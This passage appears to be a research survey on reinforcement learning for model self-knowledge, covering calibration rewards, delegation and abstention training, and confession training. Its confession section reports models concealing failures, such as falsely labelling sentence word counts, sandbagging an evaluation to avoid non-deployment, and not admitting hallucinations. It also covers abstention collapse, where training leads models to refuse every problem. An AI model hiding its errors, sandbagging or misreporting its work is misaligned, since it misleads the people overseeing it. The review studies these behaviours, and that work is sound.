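Calibration would improve if the average confidence fell. Training can lower it by making confident responses less likely, but those responses are correct more often, so accuracy would fall too. Ma and colleagues express this as an inner product, which is negative when two directions of change oppose each other:

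inner product = −(slope of the calibration loss) × covariance(correctness, confidence)

The slope is positive for an overconfident model and the covariance is positive by assumption, so the product is negative.

However, the derivation treats accuracy as fixed within the calibration loss, although the loss as they define it compares confidence with the model's current accuracy. An overconfident model can also close the gap by answering more questions correctly. For a squared loss, including this effect gives

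inner product = 2 × (confidence − accuracy) × [variance(correctness) − covariance(correctness, confidence)]

Under the same assumptions, this is always positive, because confidence lies between 0 and 1 and its covariance with correctness can't exceed the variance of correctness, so the two goals support each other. The proof therefore applies to training that pulls confidence towards a fixed accuracy target, but it does not establish a conflict in RLCR, where the calibration term uses each answer's correctness.

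The RLCR formula may also weaken the incentive to solve hard problems. At a given confidence q, a correct answer earns 2q more reward than a wrong one, whereas the difference under RLVR is always 1. The RLCR difference is 1.8 for an overconfident model that states 0.9, but only 0.4 for a model that accurately states 0.2 on a hard problem. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, would cancel this effect if every answer in the group had the same confidence. When confidence varies, that variation could still outweigh the weaker signal for correctness.

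### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), gives the two parts of a response separate rewards. The reward for the reasoning and answer is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The reward for the stated confidence is the negative of its distance from a target, which is the average of that answer's correctness and the accuracy of its group. GRPO computes an advantage for each part and applies it only to the tokens in that part, so a poor confidence estimate does not make the reasoning before it less likely.

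Suppose two of eight answers to a question are correct. The group accuracy is 0.25, so the target is 0.625 for the two correct answers and 0.125 for the six wrong ones. Using the group accuracy reduces the noise from individual outcomes, and including each answer's own result rewards the model for telling correct answers from wrong ones. But DCPO penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, and Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule. A model that couldn't tell the eight answers apart would minimise its penalty by stating 0.125, the most common target, even though its chance of being correct is 0.25.

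Ma and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, with the same five mathematics benchmarks as in their RLVR experiment.

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for confidence | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, not asked for confidence | 60.4% | 0.248 (from token probabilities) |
| GRPO, asked for confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

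DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO while reducing the untrained model's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128. RLCR had already reduced it to 0.139, so DCPO's main advantage over RLCR here is accuracy. RLCR scored 3.9 points below GRPO when GRPO was not asked for its confidence, but only 0.9 points below when both models had to state theirs.

RLCR did better than that second version of GRPO on the three easier benchmarks and worse only on the two AIME contests, by 7 points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. This would be expected if RLCR weakens learning on hard problems, but each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gaps amount to one or two problems each. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and calibration error doubled to 0.258. This result is better evidence that separation helps than the proof is.

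Fan and colleagues ran the methods again, with three training runs for each. RLCR again lost some accuracy compared with GRPO, scoring 68.2% against 70.6% in mathematics and 55.3% against 58.1% in programming. DCPO again largely avoided this loss, scoring 72.2% and 57.6%, but its calibration was less impressive than in the original study. In mathematics its calibration error was 0.217, compared with 0.159 for RLCR and 0.199 for GRPO, which had no calibration reward. In programming its error was 0.153, about twice RLCR's 0.075.

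### Confidence without a written number

Models tend to reuse a few numbers when they write their confidence. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, correct and wrong answers often came with exactly the same number, even after training with RLCR or DCPO. To see how much information this hides, the researchers calculated the average confidence implied by the probabilities the model gave to all the digits it might have written, which required no further training.

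| Method | AUROC in mathematics, written number | AUROC in mathematics, average over digits | AUROC in programming, written number | AUROC in programming, average over digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.644 | 0.765 | 0.690 | 0.782 |
| GRPO | 0.775 | 0.864 | 0.753 | 0.833 |
| RLCR | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| DCPO | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.776 | 0.849 |

RLCR and DCPO both had a higher AUROC than GRPO when confidence was read from the written numbers, but almost all of that advantage disappeared when the average over digits was used instead. Much of their improvement in discrimination in these experiments thus seems to come from better expressing in writing information that ordinary GRPO models already have. The same is not true of calibration, because using the averages hardly changed GRPO's calibration error.

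Fan and colleagues' own method, CREDO (Confidence REaDOut), avoids written numbers altogether. They reserve two tokens, H and L, and place a slot for one of them after the answer and an analysis of its uncertainty. The confidence is the model's relative preference for H:

c = P(H) / [P(H) + P(L)]

Because the confidence c is a continuous function of the model's parameters, CREDO can train it directly by reducing its squared distance from a target, instead of sampling a number and rewarding it afterwards. The target again combines each answer's result with the group's accuracy. CREDO also uses c when training the model's answers, giving more weight to surprising outcomes such as confident mistakes.

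In the run used to test each component, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy in mathematics, with a calibration error of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. Without the written analysis, accuracy fell to 70.9% and AUROC to 0.902, while calibration error barely changed. Of the half of CREDO's mathematics answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were correct, compared with 95.8% for DCPO and 95.2% for RLCR.

CREDO's confidence isn't fully specific to the answer, because mixing in the group's accuracy pulls it towards the model's success rate on the question. For example, if a model correctly estimates that an answer has a 90% chance of being right, on a question it gets right only 30% of the time, the best value of c is about 0.64 with eight answers in a group and equal weights. Like P(True), CREDO computes confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model write it in words.

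### Unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues found that the HotpotQA model's calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the six other datasets, but RLVR's error on those six was higher, at 0.46. The HotpotQA model's AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.69 to 0.68. Results on individual datasets can mislead. RLVR looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it stated high confidence on everything and all the methods answered about 90% of the questions correctly.

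Models trained with RLCR also became less consistent on unfamiliar tasks, where their confidences in incompatible answers to the same question, given over repeated attempts, often added up to more than 1. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR by having the model list several answers at once and state a confidence for each. Where only one answer can be right, a formatting rule requires the confidences to add up to no more than 1. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the average number of correct diagnoses among three rose from 0.65 to 0.77, but the accuracy of the top diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%.

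Fan and colleagues trained models on mathematics and tested them on programming, and also did the reverse. On programming, the RLCR model trained on mathematics had a calibration error of 0.228, three times that of the RLCR model trained on programming. Its AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.792 compared with 0.815. The model could still rank its answers fairly well by how likely they were to be correct, but it misjudged how often it would succeed overall, which it had less opportunity to learn for a new kind of task.

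DCPO's calibration carried over from programming to mathematics, but not the reverse. After training on programming, its calibration error in mathematics was 0.205, compared with 0.335 for GRPO and 0.117 for CREDO, which had the lowest error. After training on mathematics, DCPO's error in programming was 0.330, slightly higher than GRPO's 0.315.

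## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to recognise problems it will fail?

Reinforcement learning can teach a small model to hand over many of the problems it would fail, before it attempts them, with little or no loss of problem-solving ability. The main evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to choose between SELF-SOLVE and DELEGATE. The results are strong in mathematics and weaker in science.

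### Training the decision

Each model trained on either 2,260 mathematics problems or 3,266 multiple-choice science questions. During RLVR, the model read a problem, wrote a short analysis and made its choice. The choice earned +1 if it matched the capability label from the initial model's five attempts and −1 otherwise.

The initial Qwen3 models chose SELF-SOLVE on nearly every problem. This is an obstacle for GRPO, which provides no learning signal when all the responses in a group earn the same reward. But if just one of 16 responses correctly chooses DELEGATE, the average reward is −0.875. That response gets an advantage of +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so delegating becomes more likely.

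Yang and colleagues therefore started with a warm-up stage that used only problems on which the initial model's 16 responses included both SELF-SOLVE and DELEGATE. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this left 183 mathematics problems. Across the four Qwen3 models, 62% to 70% of the selected problems had a DELEGATE label, compared with 20% to 34% of the full set. They then trained the models on all the problems. Without the warm-up, the 8-billion-parameter model chose SELF-SOLVE on 484 of the 490 test problems and had a macro F1 of 0.49, the same as before training. With the warm-up, it reached 0.77. They skipped this stage for the two OLMo2 models, whose choices already varied enough.

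The researchers compared RLVR with three kinds of SFT on the same labels:

- In label-only SFT, the model learned to output the correct choice and nothing else.
- In SFT with its own rationales, the initial model saw the correct choice and wrote a justification for it, and training then taught the model to produce both.
- In SFT with a teacher's rationales, a much larger Qwen3 model wrote the justifications.

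A justification written to fit a known label may contain nothing that would have led the model to that label. RLVR partly avoids this problem because it reinforces analyses the model wrote before choosing a label.

### Training can change the ability being assessed

Labels from the initial model can go out of date during training. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems and learns to choose SELF-SOLVE on exactly those 60. If the training also makes it worse at mathematics, so that it can now solve only six of them, it will still choose SELF-SOLVE on all 60 and be wrong about 54. Its choices would be 100% accurate when scored against the original labels.

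To catch this, Yang and colleagues sampled five new answers per problem from each trained model, relabelled the problems using those answers, and scored the model's choices against the new labels. They also measured how much of the initial model's accuracy each trained model had kept. Label-only SFT on science questions showed why both checks were necessary. As training continued, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's macro F1 rose against the original labels but fell against the new ones, and its accuracy on the questions fell sharply.

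The table gives macro F1 against the new labels.

| Subject and model | Before training | SFT, label only | SFT, own rationales | SFT, teacher's rationales | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Maths, Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
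| Maths, OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Maths, OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Science, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Science, Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Science, Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Science, OLMo2-7B | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Science, OLMo2-13B | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

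RLVR scored highest for every model in mathematics, but it beat label-only SFT by only 0.01 and 0.02 for the two largest Qwen3 models. Some of the mathematics score comes from telling easy problems from hard ones, but the study's tests against generic difficulty, benchmark identity and a comparison model suggest that not all of it does.

In science, RLVR scored the same as the teacher's rationales for two models and lower than both kinds of rationale for Qwen3-14B. The scores were also modest, since guessing at random at a suitable rate would score 0.50 for Qwen3-4B. Checking whether five sampled answers agree worked better, with a macro F1 of 0.75 for Qwen3-4B and 0.76 for OLMo2-7B. But that method needs five full answers, whereas the trained Qwen3-4B decides after writing fewer than 200 tokens.

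The methods differed most in how much ability they preserved. RLVR models kept on average 101% of their original accuracy in mathematics and 102% in science, while models trained with label-only SFT kept 34% and 20%. Among the label-only models, the two largest Qwen3 models kept 84% and 89% in mathematics, and the other four kept between 2% and 13%. Perhaps those four learned to respond to any problem with a single word. Models trained with SFT on rationales kept between 83% and 91% on average, depending on the subject and who wrote the rationales.

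### Is the comparison with supervised training fair?

The main experiments used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for RLVR. A higher rate changes the parameters more at each step, which could explain some of the lost ability. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the methods again on the two smallest Qwen3 models, with three runs of each. They tried lower learning rates, a penalty for drifting from the initial model, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They also mixed in ordinary problem-solving examples and gave SFT the same warm-up as RLVR.

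Several of these changes preserved nearly all of the model's ability in mathematics, but models trained with RLVR still made better choices. In mathematics, RLVR scored 0.84 for the smaller model and 0.85 for the larger one, while the best supervised methods scored 0.73 and 0.75. The gap was smaller in science. For the larger model, RLVR scored 0.67 and the closest supervised method scored 0.65, which is within the variation between runs, but that supervised method had reduced the model's accuracy by 11%.

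All the supervised methods in this comparison used the teacher's rationales, except for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The comparison therefore doesn't show how label-only SFT would have done with gentler training, although label-only SFT nearly matched RLVR on mathematics for the two largest Qwen3 models. RLVR also learned from 16 sampled responses to each problem, which takes more computation than learning from one written example.

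RLVR's advantage is clearer in the individual decisions. After SFT with a teacher's rationales, Qwen3-4B chose SELF-SOLVE on 82.4% of the mathematics problems, nearly the same as the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its choices were right, fewer than if it had chosen SELF-SOLVE every time. With RLVR, 87.8% were right.

### Did the model's abilities stay the same?

An unchanged average could still hide gains on some problems and losses on others. Yang and colleagues compared individual capability labels before and after RLVR, using the two smallest Qwen3 models on mathematics and programming. On average 4.5% of the labels changed, less than the roughly 5.4% expected from sampling noise alone. They also compared success rates over 32 attempts per problem and found a statistically clear change in only 32 of 4,848 comparisons, all in programming. Small changes on individual problems could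 have gone undetected.

This stability is good for users, but it limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. If a model's abilities hardly change, choices learned from the original labels will remain accurate whether or not the model can detect a change. The study does not test whether a trained model would choose SELF-SOLVE more often after learning new mathematics, or less often after training that damaged its skills.

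### Transfer to new subjects

The trained models also made better choices in a subject they had not practised assessing. Yang and colleagues tested the two smallest Qwen3 models on 722 Python problems. Before training, the models delegated at most two.

| Model and training subject | Macro F1 before training | Macro F1 after training | Problems delegated | Success rate on delegated problems | Success rate on kept problems |
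|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 0.36 | 0.64 | 124 | 15% | 67% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 0.36 | 0.58 | 92 | 13% | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 0.41 | 0.57 | 58 | 20% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.41 | 0.63 | 81 | 18% | 74% |

The models chose well when they delegated, but they did not delegate enough. The smaller model trained on mathematics would be expected to fail about 305 of the 722 problems on a single attempt. The problems it delegated accounted for about 105 of those expected failures, or roughly a third.

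Transfer was stronger from science to mathematics than from mathematics to science. Models trained on science scored 0.79 and 0.78 on mathematics, nearly as well as models trained on mathematics. When models trained on mathematics were tested on science, the smaller one scored 0.63 and the larger one scored only 0.51, close to chance.

### When is a problem worth delegating?

The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained from delegating to a larger one, as the 4-billion-parameter model did in the earlier routing example. Alone, it answered 60% of the mathematics test correctly. Accuracy rose to 73% when it delegated 96 of the 490 problems, and to 65% when the 96 problems were picked at random.

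But a problem that the small model will fail is not always worth delegating, because the large model may fail it too. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the +1 and −1 rewards with the expected result of each choice:

- SELF-SOLVE earns the small model's success rate on the problem.
- DELEGATE earns the large model's success rate minus a fixed cost.

Suppose the small model succeeds 10% of the time, the large one succeeds 30% of the time, and delegating carries a penalty of 0.3. The expected reward is 0.1 for SELF-SOLVE and 0 for DELEGATE, so the small model should attempt the problem itself even though it will probably fail. On science questions, models trained with this reward achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than the other practical routing methods in the comparison. Such a model has to predict another model's success as well as its own, so its choices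 don't measure self-assessment alone.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Capability labels require the model to attempt each problem many times, and the attempts must be checked. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tries to avoid both requirements by using the model's agreement with itself as the reward. The model proposes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible. It then judges each task eight times, and the reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority.

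This reward measures consistency, which can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a model cannot do a task but calls it feasible in five of eight judgments. The reward is 0.625, and three of the judgments are right. If training makes the model call the task feasible all eight times, the reward rises to 1 and none of the judgments are right. Agreement helps only if the majority is usually correct to begin with, and the model never attempts the tasks during training to test whether it is.

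The model can also raise its reward by proposing tasks that are easy to classify. Kale and Dhami saw this happen when the model proposed tasks that were too simple or needlessly complex, and they added filters for repetitive tasks, unnatural wording and giveaway words such as "video". Some tasks also blur the difference between inability and refusal. One of Qwen's "infeasible" examples asks for a way to extract social security numbers from customer emails, which a model may be able to do but refuse.

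The paper reports relative gains of up to 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on tasks it generated itself rose from 33.6% to 43.1%. This "accuracy" again measures consistency, which here means whether the model later places a task in the category it wrote the task for.

The external test used 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. Llama's F1 rose from 56.1% to 63.1%, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 62.2% to 68.3%. If this is the F1 for one of the two categories, as is usual, putting every question in that category would score 66.7%, so Llama remained below this baseline and Qwen only just passed it. The test also covers questions that nobody can answer, rather than questions that a particular model will get wrong.

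It is also unclear how the reward could have worked as described. Kale and Dhami list a temperature of zero for the eight judgments, and at that setting a model should give almost the same response to the same prompt every time. Unless the examples in the prompt changed between judgments, the judgments would nearly always agree, and almost every task would earn the full reward.

A reward can use tasks from the model itself and still depend on real results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path of Self-Evolving Large Language Models*, had a 3-billion-parameter model write short programs and predict how often it would work out their output correctly. The model then made the attempts, and its prediction earned

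reward = 1 − |measured success rate − predicted success rate|

If the model predicts five successes in eight attempts and achieves two, it earns 0.625. Repeating the same wrong prediction would not help. The model could still earn a high reward by writing only trivial or impossible programs, whose success rates are easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues used the predictions mainly to improve training, as one input in deciding which failed tasks to send to a stronger model for a solution. Their main results are therefore about problem-solving, with average scores on mathematics benchmarks rising by a relative 54%.

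### Rewarding "I don't know"

Abstention training teaches a model both to solve problems and to recognise those it will fail. A correct answer receives the highest reward, "I don't know" a lower one, and a wrong answer the lowest. The method doesn't require labels showing which problems the model can solve, and the rewards reflect the model's ability as it improves.

The rewards determine when a model should abstain. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention c, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above c. *TIAR* (2026) points out that another common scheme, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, fixes this threshold at 50%. It proposes an abstention reward that rises from 0 when half of the model's attempts at the question succeed to 1 when they all fail. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When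 Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the abstention reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

Training can teach a model never to answer. Early on, when the model fails most problems, abstaining often earns a higher reward than trying. As the model abstains more, it makes fewer attempts that could succeed. Once every response in a group abstains, GRPO has no training signal. *KARL* (2026) found this collapse on factual questions and calls it the "abstention trap". *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains the collapse theoretically and contrasts it with RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues that bases the reward on both correctness and stated confidence.

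Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, produced the same collapse in a maze, where an agent could try to reach a goal or retreat to a safe square. With a reward of 0.4 for retreating, agents trained with GRPO and with a related algorithm, RLOO, soon retreated every time. With a reward of 0.1, the RLOO agent hardly ever did. Their own method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

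objective = (1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log P(no error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, which strongly pushes the model to keep trying. The formula also changes which behaviour is best. If c is 0.8 and the model has a fixed 10% chance of solving a problem, always abstaining gives the highest average reward, but this objective is highest when the model attempts the problem about 22% of the time.

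Arora and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics. Each model learned to follow instructions setting one of five levels of caution, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME contest problems, the most cautious instruction reduced the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Both models made fewer errors for a given success rate than RLCR-trained models that abstained when their confidence fell below a chosen threshold.

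The AIME result is impressive for anyone who has to check the answers, but it also shows that the collapse is not purely a fault of the algorithm. The published figures imply that the most cautious setting solved at most 17.8% of the problems, so its average reward under the original scheme, with c at 0.8, was at most 0.76. Never answering would have earned 0.80. When problems are this hard and abstaining is rewarded this highly, the reward favours a model that always abstains.

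In the game Minesweeper, the more cautious model also won more often. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only to win won 67.4% of test games and hit a mine in 17.0%. A model trained with GracefulRL, with c set to 0.5, won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely led the model to positions that were easier to win from.

Abstention in these mathematics experiments is a different skill from choosing DELEGATE in advance, because the model works on the problem first. It may abstain after reaching a contradiction or failing to recall a technique, and by then it has done most of the work of an attempt. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) treats abstention as an action that a model can take at any point in its reasoning, which could save some of that work.

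### Longer tasks and specific weaknesses

Most of these experiments used problems with a single checkable answer and models with at most 14 billion parameters. Larger models may respond differently, and the Qwen3 warm-up already had fewer mixed responses to use for the larger models. Capability labels are also hard to obtain for work such as legal advice, where no automatic check can show whether an attempt succeeded.

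Failure on long tasks can also be hard to predict because the first prompt may reveal little about how the attempt will go. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, one test had an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent always choose its most likely response, and it gave a confidence of exactly 0.50 before the first step of all 64 household tasks. Delegating individual steps may suit such tasks better. *EdgeWise* (2026) trained a small model to do this, first with SFT and then with RL. After SFT alone, the model could format a request for help correctly but did not choose the right steps to delegate. This resembles the gap between SFT and RLVR in the mathematics experiments.

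A model that answers DELEGATE or "I don't know" does not identify its weakness. It might lack a theorem, tend to make arithmetic slips or be unable to finish within the length limit. The models often write an explanation first, but the rewards depend only on the outcome. A model that delegates a geometry problem because it "requires advanced algebra" gets the same +1 as one that identifies the real difficulty.

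## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to describe a failure after it happens?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write reflections that lead to better second attempts, and to admit more often that it broke an instruction. There is much less evidence that it can teach a model to say correctly why it failed. Researchers have rewarded written diagnoses either for being helpful or for being true, and a diagnosis can easily be one without the other. For example, "I don't know the theorem this problem needs" may be true but unhelpful, while "Check every sign" may help a model find a mistake that had nothing to do with signs.

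### Rewarding a reflection that helps

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, trained models to write better reflections on their own failed attempts. The method works as follows:

1. The model attempts a task, and an automatic check rejects the answer.
2. The prompt tells the model that it failed and asks for a short explanation to help it do better next time.
3. The model tries the same task again, with its explanation still in the conversation.
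4. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO rewards the tokens in the explanation and no others.

Bensal and colleagues gave no reward to the correct answer itself, so that models would learn to reflect in general instead of specialising in one task.

The experiments used two tasks. In function calling, the model has to pick the right software tool from a short list and fill in its parameters exactly. In equation writing, it has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 76 from 4, 4, 23 and 73 by writing (4 × 23 − 73) × 4. The models had 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, and each one trained on problems it had failed.

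The table gives accuracy before and after training. "Within two tries" counts a problem as solved if either attempt succeeded. The last column is the share of first-try failures that the second try solved, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Task and model | First try | Within two tries | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6% → 48.6% | 34.8% → 52.9% | 3% → 8% |
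| Functions, Qwen2-7B | 66.4% → 72.2% | 69.4% → 77.3% | 9% → 18% |
| Functions, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9% → 68.7% | 70.9% → 74.9% | 17% → 20% |
| Functions, Phi-3.5-mini | 47.5% → 52.9% | 50.2% → 56.0% | 5% → 7% |
| Equations, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0% → 34.9% | 10.2% → 45.0% | 4% → 16% |
| Equations, Qwen2.5-3B | 18.8% → 33.9% | 29.0% → 47.3% | 13% → 20% |
| Equations, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% → 41.6% | 38.0% → 50.3% | 9% → 15% |
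| Equations, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% → 8.8% | 4.6% → 17.8% | 2% → 10% |
| Equations, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% → 8.8% | 3.0% → 13.8% | 1% → 5% |
| Equations, Palmyra 1.7B | 26.8% → 33.3% | 31.8% → 38.6% | 7% → 8% |

The paper's headline gains are 34.7 percentage points in equation writing and 18.1 in function calling. Both are for 1.5-billion-parameter models and measure how much training raised accuracy within two tries. Averaged over the models, most of the improvement came on the first try, before the model had written any reflection. First-try gains account for 7.8 of the 9.0 points in function calling and 12.3 of the 16.0 in equation writing.

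Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice in reflecting improved the models' reasoning more generally. The reflections may also have taught the models how to do the task. A reflection can include a new solution or a rule such as "use every number exactly once", and making those words more likely may help on the next problem too. In the example they print, the trained model's reflection is shorter, clearer and more general than the original one. A reflection that would fit any failed equation can be good advice without identifying the error in this one.

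### Why a successful retry is weak evidence

A retry gives the model another chance to succeed, whatever it wrote after the first attempt. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, a plain second attempt, with nothing written in between, will also succeed 30% of the time. The share of failures recovered rose for all ten models in the table, but so did their first-try accuracy, so plain second attempts would presumably have succeeded more often too.

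The reward can also favour general advice over a correct diagnosis. Suppose a retry succeeds 30% of the time after an irrelevant note, 40% after a correct account of the error, and 50% after a reminder about the answer format. Training then pushes the model towards the reminder, because it earns the highest average reward.

An automatic check finds the failure in both training and testing, and the prompt includes that result, so the model doesn't have to notice the failure itself.

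Bensal and colleagues don't report the comparisons that would show what the reflections contribute. The most useful ones would give the model its second attempt with:

- no reflection, to measure the effect of a second sample
- a fixed reminder of the rules, to measure the effect of general advice
- its own reflection with any worked solution removed
- a reflection that it wrote about a different error.

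The swapped reflection is the most informative comparison because it has the same style and length as the real one. Ideally, both reflections would come from failed attempts at the same problem that went wrong in different ways. If the retry succeeded equally often with either, diagnosing the particular error would not have helped.

In both tasks, researchers could also check directly whether a reflection is true, even when the retry fails. They could compare it with the output of a short program that detects whether a failed equation repeated a number, left one out or missed the target, or whether a failed function call had the wrong tool or a wrong parameter.

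### Rewarding an honest confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes using a reward for honesty to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. After answering, the model is prompted by a system message to write a "confession" that lists the instructions and objectives the answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

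A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and then confesses keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for confessing. If confessing could lower the reward for the answer, training would encourage concealment. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained the model on confessions 25% of the time and used ordinary RL on tasks for the rest.

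Because the answer and the confession come from the same parameters, confession training could still affect the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training added parameters to produce the honest reports and switching them off while the main model answers. But sharing parameters may also have an advantage. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up from OpenAI, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a confessing model can draw on its internal activations from when it wrote the answer. They have not yet tested whether this makes its confessions more accurate.

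### Missed and false admissions

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research paper, reports 12 evaluations in which OpenAI tested the model on datasets designed to provoke misbehaviour. They covered following instructions, resisting attempts to get around safety rules and giving accurate facts. One asked the model to write a script that runs in essentially zero seconds, which is impossible. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour.

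OpenAI reports a 4.4% average probability that the model misbehaved and then failed to confess. This appears to be a share of all responses, so it is a poor measure of honesty by itself. A model that misbehaved in 4.4% of responses and never admitted it would get the same figure.

The summary gives more detail for the five evaluations of hallucination, in which the model may state invented facts.

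| | Admitted hallucinating | Did not admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures add up to 95.3%, and the summary does not explain the other 4.7%. If those responses are excluded, the model failed to admit 7% of its hallucinations. If they were all missed admissions, it failed to admit 16%. False admissions were more common. The model confessed to hallucinating in 21% of the responses where it had not.

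The confessions are still quite informative about whether the model had hallucinated. They have an AUROC of 0.86 when treated as yes-or-no predictions. But that score pools five evaluations, so part of it could come from the model recognising which kinds of question tend to produce hallucinations.

A high confession rate also means little without a comparison, because models sometimes make false admissions. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits they had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four of these traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If researchers had trained one of these traits into Llama and then counted its confessions, some of those confessions would have come from its general readiness to confess.

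Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the original model already tended to deny misbehaviour or not mention it. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was much more likely to name a specific objective it had failed because of the misbehaviour. The original model more often said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved.

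The results appeared to get worse on one test, which looked for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. The model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. A diagnosis should include that reason.

### Did the model notice the failure?

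A model that doesn't report a failure may have missed it, or may have detected it and left it out. OpenAI's published example is closer to the second case. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure and that it should approximate. It then labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" regardless of their actual length. In its confession, it reported that the counts were wrong.

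Here the model had at least recognised the risk of failure before it answered, and its answer concealed the problem. OpenAI reports other cases in which the model hid behaviour in its answer and then admitted to it in the confession. But the model may have discovered some failures only while confessing, because the request for a confession makes it go back over each instruction. In the letter example, it rechecked the length of the first sentence while confessing.

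According to OpenAI, almost all the missed admissions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise its mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise found that the model was more likely to confess to intentional misbehaviour than to a failure caused by confusion. These findings are reassuring about deliberate concealment, at least in these tests. But they show a serious limit on self-diagnosis, because most ordinary weaknesses are errors that the model doesn't notice, presumably including slips such as a dropped minus sign in an equation.

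Confession training rewards accurate self-assessment, so it could help with unnoticed errors by teaching the model to check its work more carefully. The published results don't show whether the model checks better or just reports more of the errors it had already detected. Distinguishing the two would require independent evidence of what information the model had, such as its written reasoning or its activations.

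### Detecting a failure without correcting it

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, looked for such evidence in activations. They interrupted models partway through mathematics problems and had each write a question testing one of its own steps. A "teacher", usually the same model in another role, answered the question, and the model then rewrote the step. Before the teacher answered, a probe used the model's activations from before and after it wrote the question to predict how often the model would reach the right answer. The study covered three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo-3-7B-Think, and involved no RL training.

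The probe's predictions contained some information about failure, but how much is uncertain. The main text gives Brier scores of 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 0.121 for the largest, while the appendix gives about 0.20 for both. The predictions correlated modestly with correctness, at 0.21 to 0.33 depending on the model.

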